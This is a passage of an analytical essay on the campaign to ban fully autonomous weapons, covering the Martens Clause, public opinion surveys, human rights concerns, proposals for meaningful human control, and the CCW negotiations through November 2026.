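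No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so Human Rights Watch and the Clinic hold that the clause applies, and they treat its last two phrases as tests. One of these, the principles of humanity, requires humane treatment and respect for human life and dignity. According to the report, fully autonomous weapons would fail this test because they lack the compassion and judgment that lead people to limit harm, and because they cannot appreciate the value of a life. Only the second reason, which concerns dignity, does not depend on how well the machines perform.

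Lawyers disagree about what follows if a weapon conflicts with humanity or public conscience. On the narrowest reading, the clause is only a reminder to states that customary law still applies where no treaty does. On the broadest, humanity and public conscience are independent legal standards, and a weapon that conflicts with either is unlawful. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, using them as guides to interpreting doubtful rules. The report rejects the narrowest reading because it would make two of the clause's three phrases redundant. It claims only that "at a minimum" states must take humanity and public conscience into account, which stops short of the broadest reading.

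Docherty was firmer about the clause when writing alone. In *Why We Need a Pre-emptive Ban on Killer Robots* (2018), a first-person article for Human Rights Watch, Docherty wrote that it creates "a legal duty to consider the moral implications of emerging technology". The subtitle of Docherty's *Banning 'Killer Robots'* (2018), in the journal *Arms Control Today*, refers to the clause's "legal obligations". However, a government could fulfil a duty to consider the moral implications and still buy the weapons.

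The United States told the CCW in 2015 that the Martens Clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any ...". Schmitt had argued in 2013 that the clause fills gaps in the law, and that existing treaties on weapons and targeting leave few gaps. *Heed the Call* replies that distinction and proportionality apply to autonomous weapons only in general terms. This is true, but it is also true of most other weapons.

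The precedents favour a modest reading of the clause. The report quotes the International Court of Justice, which in 1996 called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology" but in the same opinion declined to rule that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance. States negotiated the report's other precedent, the protocol on blinding lasers, after campaigners had appealed to humanity and conscience. That appeal served as a reason to make new law, and the report uses it the same way when it recommends a treaty.

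### Measuring public conscience

To establish what public conscience dictates, Human Rights Watch and the Clinic looked at the opinions of the public and of governments. They cited four surveys:

- In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter found that 55 percent of Americans opposed the trend towards using fully autonomous weapons. Among active-duty military personnel, 73 percent did.
- In 2015 the Open Robotics Initiative questioned more than 1,000 people from 54 countries, and 56 percent opposed developing and using the weapons. Thirty-four percent of all respondents gave as their reason that humans should always make life-and-death decisions.
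- In 2017 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 11,500 people in 25 countries, and 56 percent opposed using the weapons.
- In a survey of about 1,000 Belgians released in July 2018, 60 percent wanted their country to support efforts towards a ban, and 23 percent did not.

Ipsos has since found slightly more opposition in polls for the campaign against the weapons. About three in five people were opposed across 26 countries in December 2018, and again across 28 countries two years later. The majorities are consistent but not overwhelming, and the 2015 survey reached only about twenty people per country. The report warns that answers depend on the question. In 2016 the political scientist Michael Horowitz showed that Americans became more favourable to the weapons when they read that they would protect US troops or that other countries were developing them. A public conscience that changes with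 the military situation is a weak basis for a prohibition, since governments will always say that the weapons protect their troops or that other countries are developing them.

The report gives more weight to people who have thought about the subject at length. In 2014 more than twenty winners of the Nobel Peace Prize and more than 160 religious leaders called for a ban. In 2017 the heads of 116 technology companies asked the CCW to act, and by June 2018 more than 3,500 scientists had signed an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. These appeals show widespread concern among experts, but petitions do not count those who declined to sign. The signatories also had different reasons. In their letter, the researchers warned mainly of an arms race, which is an argument about security rather than conscience.

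Companies' promises have not lasted as well. After more than 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised in June 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that commitment in February 2025.

By April 2018, 26 governments supported a pre-emptive ban, and more than 100 wanted some legally binding instrument. The African Group called it "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" to let machines decide who lives or dies. The report also counts the many other states that favour human control over the use of force, because requiring such control amounts to banning weapons without it. Docherty makes the same argument in Arms Control Today. It is logically sound, but as Heller notes, states disagree about what meaningful human control requires. A government can endorse the phrase and believe that its own weapons already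 comply. The UN General Assembly's resolution of December 2024, which passed by 166 votes to three with 15 abstentions, is similarly limited as evidence because it arranged consultations without condemning the weapons.

### Six human rights, in war and in policing

Human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war, and its rules on killing are stricter. Police in Dallas killed a gunman with a robot in 2016, although an officer controlled it. The 2014 report examined three rights and principles that autonomous weapons would threaten, and *A Hazard to Human Rights* expanded the list to six.

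Under the right to life, police may use force only if it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. The report says a machine is unlikely to read a tone of voice or a facial expression well enough to judge a threat. People might also behave differently in front of an armed robot, which might mistake their fear for aggression. The report adds that there is "little prospect" of a machine that could defuse a standoff as a person could, repeating the 2014 report almost word for word. AI systems could hold fluent conversations by 2025, so this claim needed a new argument. The point about frightened people is more convincing, because someone facing an armed machine may not trust it however well it talks. In war, whether a killing violates the right to life depends mostly on the rules of distinction and proportionality.

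The right of peaceful assembly raises similar problems of interpretation. Demonstrators may wear helmets or gas masks or carry mock weapons, and a peaceful march may include a few violent people or come under attack from opponents. According to the report, a machine probably could not tell an aggressor from someone acting in self-defence. The report also argues that the mere existence of such weapons could deter people from protesting, particularly under an abusive government. That argument applies even if the machines make no mistakes, and a more accurate weapon might frighten protesters more. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, concluded in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly.

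The third principle is human dignity, presented as the foundation of the other rights. The fourth, non-discrimination, has the most concrete evidence. In a study of three commercial systems that identify gender from faces, the error rate for light-skinned men never exceeded 0.8 percent, but for darker-skinned women it was above 20 percent in one system and above 34 percent in the other two. A weapon trained on military records might learn to treat young men as combatants. It might also mistake a cane for a gun. In one test, an AI model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, and with more data it predicted with greater confidence that wheelchairs move forwards.

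The report has much less on border control than on policing. It cites E. Tendayi Achiume, then the UN special rapporteur on racism, who urged states in 2020 to address the disproportionate effects the weapons could have on refugees and migrants if governments used them at borders. The evidence on discrimination comes from civilian software, so any conclusion about weapons is a prediction. The evidence is a good reason to expect unequal errors, but developers can measure and reduce these, as Heller points out, and soldiers and police officers have biases too.

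Reducing the errors could make the fifth problem worse, because developers would need more data about the people their systems misidentify. The report argues that collecting this data would require mass surveillance, which violates the right to privacy because it is neither necessary nor proportionate. This argument applies to weapons that recognise people, but not to a drone designed to find armoured vehicles, since its developers can obtain pictures of those vehicles without monitoring people.

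The report's discussion of the last right, the right to a remedy, mostly restates the accountability gap. Its examples of immunity from civil suits come from American military contracting, and a company that sold robots to a city's police could not easily claim the same immunity.

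## A treaty on human control: the proposals of 2016 to 2026

Human Rights Watch and the Clinic called for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control before they had worked out what that control would involve. A treaty has to define it, because the definition determines which weapons are illegal. Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, had introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013. In a paper they gave CCW delegates in April 2016, Human Rights Watch and the Clinic made meaningful human control the core of their proposal. They argued that people should control both the selection of targets and the use of force against them.

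The requirement of human control connects the earlier arguments, because someone who controls an attack can weigh the harm to civilians against the military advantage, and a court can try that person if the attack was a crime. The requirement also makes the case for a treaty depend less on predictions about what machines will never be able to do.

The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which came from a Pentagon directive issued two days after *Losing Humanity*. The 2016 paper called "control" the stronger word. A commander can exercise judgment when launching a drone and then have no control over what it does for the next two days.

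Docherty also argued that the idea was old. In Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2018), Docherty cited a 1907 Hague convention that restricted sea mines unless they became harmless within an hour after "the person who laid them ceases to control them". This precedent is weaker than Docherty suggested, because the one-hour rule applied only to mines that drifted freely. Anchored mines remained lawful if they became harmless on breaking loose, although they too explode without anyone's decision. The Mine Ban Treaty, Docherty's other example, is a stronger precedent because it bans mines that a person sets off by stepping on or approaching them, but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote control.

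### What control consists of

*New Weapons, Proven Precedent*, the joint report of October 2020, divides control into three types of components. Decision-making components give the operator the means to judge an attack, such as an understanding of what the system might identify as a target and enough time to think. Technological components are features of the weapon, such as a way for a person to intervene after activating it. Operational components limit where, when and against what the weapon can be used, for example by confining its search to a small area. No component is sufficient alone, but each can add to the operator's control.

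This is more useful than the bare phrase because designers and commanders can see from it what they could change, though not how much control is enough. The C-RAM gun system gives its operator only half a second to veto, but its operational limits are strong because it stays in one place and fires at incoming rockets and shells. In a statement to the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that drafts possible rules, Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that the value of a "kill switch" depends on how long the operator has to use it. By that standard, the C-RAM operator's veto is nearly worthless, and any meaningful control has to come from the limits on place and target.

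According to the same statement, "absolute human control is not required", but people must exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before". This excludes some of the advance limits on civilian harm that Schmitt had proposed. But states could still disagree about whether "long before" means ten minutes or a day.

### The parts of the treaty and their models

The treaty proposed in the 2020 report has three parts. The first is a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. Because this obligation governs conduct rather than particular weapons, it would also cover technology that the negotiators had not foreseen. The closest rule in existing law is in the first protocol of 1977, which requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations.

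The second part would prohibit states from using systems that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, for instance because nobody can predict how the software will behave. It would also prohibit them from using autonomous weapons that target people. The Mine Ban Treaty similarly bans mines designed for people but not those designed for vehicles. This distinction is easier to justify on practical grounds than by the argument from dignity, since a drone that targets tanks also kills their crews.

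The third part consists of positive obligations, which would require states to keep every other autonomous weapon under meaningful human control, using the components described above. Combining bans with duties to act comes from the humanitarian treaties, although their best-known duties concern victims and contaminated land.

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a good model for the treaty's overall design because it combines a prohibition with a positive obligation. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently and requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against blinding people with other lasers, such as those that measure distance. China, Russia and the United States have all joined it. In a November 2015 paper, Human Rights Watch and the Clinic presented the protocol to CCW delegates mainly as a precedent for banning a weapon before armies use it.

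Blinding lasers were an easier case for a treaty, partly because armed forces had little to lose and partly because a laser built to blind is a distinct piece of equipment. Whether a person controls a drone, however, may depend on a software setting that an army could change overnight and an inspector might never see.

### The case for leaving the CCW

*Crunch Time on Killer Robots* appeared in December 2021, shortly before a CCW review conference that failed to agree on negotiations. In November 2022, *An Agenda for Action* urged states that wanted a treaty to negotiate it outside the CCW, either through a stand-alone process, as states had done for landmines and cluster munitions, or through the UN General Assembly, as they had done for the nuclear weapons ban. It recommended both routes because they allow states with a common purpose to work to a deadline, include a wide range of participants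 and decide by vote.

A stand-alone treaty process mostly attracts governments that already accept its aim, so it can move quickly and produce a strong text. General Assembly negotiations are open to every UN member, including opponents, who can argue for weaker language but cannot veto the result.

At first the General Assembly only collected opinions. Human Rights Watch (2024) argued for a binding instrument in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, and that August it called for negotiations in a new forum. The Assembly held its first meeting on autonomous weapons in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials attended from 96 countries, including at least two dozen that had not joined the CCW, according to the Human Rights Watch news release *UN* (2025).

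Human Rights Watch's topic page *Killer Robots* records that Docherty spoke on legal considerations on the first day. Docherty also presented *A Hazard to Human Rights* on the sidelines. In the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Docherty stressed that governments would use the weapons in policing and border control as well as in war. This was a good reason to prefer the General Assembly to the CCW, which Human Rights Watch complained had focused narrowly on military, legal and technological questions under the laws of war. Docherty also urged governments to "seize every opportunity" to work towards a treaty, which left room for using both forums.

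### The draft text of September 2026

In 2023 the CCW's members told the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". From 2024 the group's Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" of these elements from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 supported that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

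Human Rights Watch (2026) told the chair in January that the draft had the right structure but weak prohibitions, which mostly repeated existing law. It asked for explicit bans on systems that target people and on those that inherently lack meaningful human control. It also wanted the chair to restore a requirement that the weapons' effects be adequately predictable and explainable to the people responsible for using them.

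On 1 September Docherty asked for less. Speaking for the organisation in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Docherty urged states to adopt the draft "in either its current form or a stronger one". The priority was to keep paragraph 36, on human control and judgment, and in particular these elements:

- oversight by a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical
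- operational restrictions, such as limits on the type of target, time, space, scale and number of engagements
- assurances that only a human can change the system's targets and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

These elements closely follow the components in the 2020 report. Docherty also wanted "human" added before both "judgment" and "control", and asked states to preserve provisions on bias, predictability and accountability. She said references to human rights law and a ban on systems that target people could "wait for negotiations". She did not repeat the January request for an explicit ban on systems without meaningful human control.

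Docherty warned that anything weaker than the draft would undo the progress states had made. Less than a week later, Human Rights Watch accepted a weaker final report. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it acknowledged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but said it was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, more bluntly described the report as heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

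### A change of view or of tactics?

In 2015 *Mind the Gap* rejected regulation as an alternative to a ban, repeating the 2014 paper's point that armies had not limited their use of cluster munitions to empty deserts. The September 2026 statement, by contrast, welcomes a "structure of prohibitions and regulations".

The regulations cover different weapons from the ban, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. *Mind the Gap* called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which by definition lack meaningful human control. The 2020 report kept that ban and added rules for autonomous weapons that people do control, which the earlier reports had mostly left out. Human Rights Watch also kept the old argument. Its 2025 statement repeated the story about the desert and argued that the level of human control should determine where a weapon is acceptable, "not the other way around".

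The texts show no change in Docherty's view of the core prohibition. Docherty's tactics changed in September 2026, with a willingness to begin negotiations without a ban on targeting people and try to add it later. Accepting regulation of other autonomous weapons looks more like a real change of position, and it creates a problem that the reports have not solved. If armies could not be trusted to confine cluster munitions to the desert, it is unclear why they would respect limits on a drone's search area or its targets. Paragraph 36 would stop the machine from changing its own targets, but an officer in a desperate battle could still switch a drone from vehicles to people. A binding rule is better than an informal assurance, but a ban on building weapons that can target people, which Docherty agreed to postpone, would be better still.

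Docherty also appears to have reversed her position on the forum. *An Agenda for Action* urged states to leave the CCW, but in 2026 she asked the CCW for a mandate to start negotiations. The change looks tactical. Human Rights Watch never withdrew its criticism of the consensus rule, and in May 2025 it still accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting it to block negotiations. By 2026, however, the CCW had a draft with wide support and a review conference in November. Asking for a mandate carried little risk, and a refusal could strengthen the case for going elsewhere, as had happened with landmines and cluster munitions. This is an inference, since Docherty did not give that reason.

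### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline.

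Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day, 16 November. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, as saying that the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak. States never formally adopted the agenda and met informally all week. The United States proposed five years of discussion on nonbinding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

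Løvold describes how the majority made concessions in the hope of winning over Russia and the United States. By Friday afternoon the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and at about two in the morning "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The Russian delegation, which reportedly said it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and both were gone by half past three.

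On 21 November the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028, but left its legal form undecided. The wording goes only slightly further than the experts' 2023 mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument", and it is not the negotiating mandate Docherty had asked for. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the talks should work out which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate. The structure Docherty supported may therefore survive, though any member can block it. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Verity Coyle, deputy director for arms at Human Rights Watch, called the outcome "disappointing" and complained that it lacked urgency while the technology was "racing ahead".

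The states that wanted a treaty could now write one without Russia and the United States. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that some observers and former military officials thought they should be prepared to do so. An obvious objection is that such a treaty would achieve little, because the states most likely to build and use the weapons would not join. Human Rights Watch relies on stigma to influence those states, and the record of cluster munitions in Ukraine gives that hope limited support.

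A treaty among only the willing states could still stop about a hundred governments from buying autonomous weapons that target people, and oblige them to prosecute companies and individuals who make or sell such weapons on their territory. That matters because some autonomous weapons are easy for criminals and armed groups to buy or even build, as Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, told NPR. The treaty would not protect anyone from the armies of states outside it. But including those states led, on the night of 20 November, to a text without any prohibitions.

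Another criticism is that campaigners think in terms of "ban or bust" and neglect lesser measures that military powers might accept, such as common standards for testing weapons. The United States launched a voluntary declaration on the military use of AI in 2023, and more than fifty states endorsed it. The criticism fits the campaign's early demands better than it fits Docherty's position in 2026, when she was willing to accept an incomplete draft and improve it later. Lesser measures were also hard to secure in Geneva, where the United States offered five years of talks about voluntary guidelines and Russia refused to negotiate.

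Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people must now pursue rules outside the CCW. Rauf told Deen that a separate process like the one Norway began for cluster munitions depends on what the talks of 2027 and 2028 produce, and on whether the majority is willing to negotiate elsewhere. When Norway began its process, it could point to a plain refusal to negotiate. The 2026 mandate is too vague to satisfy almost anyone who wanted a treaty, but it gives cautious governments a reason to wait until 2028.
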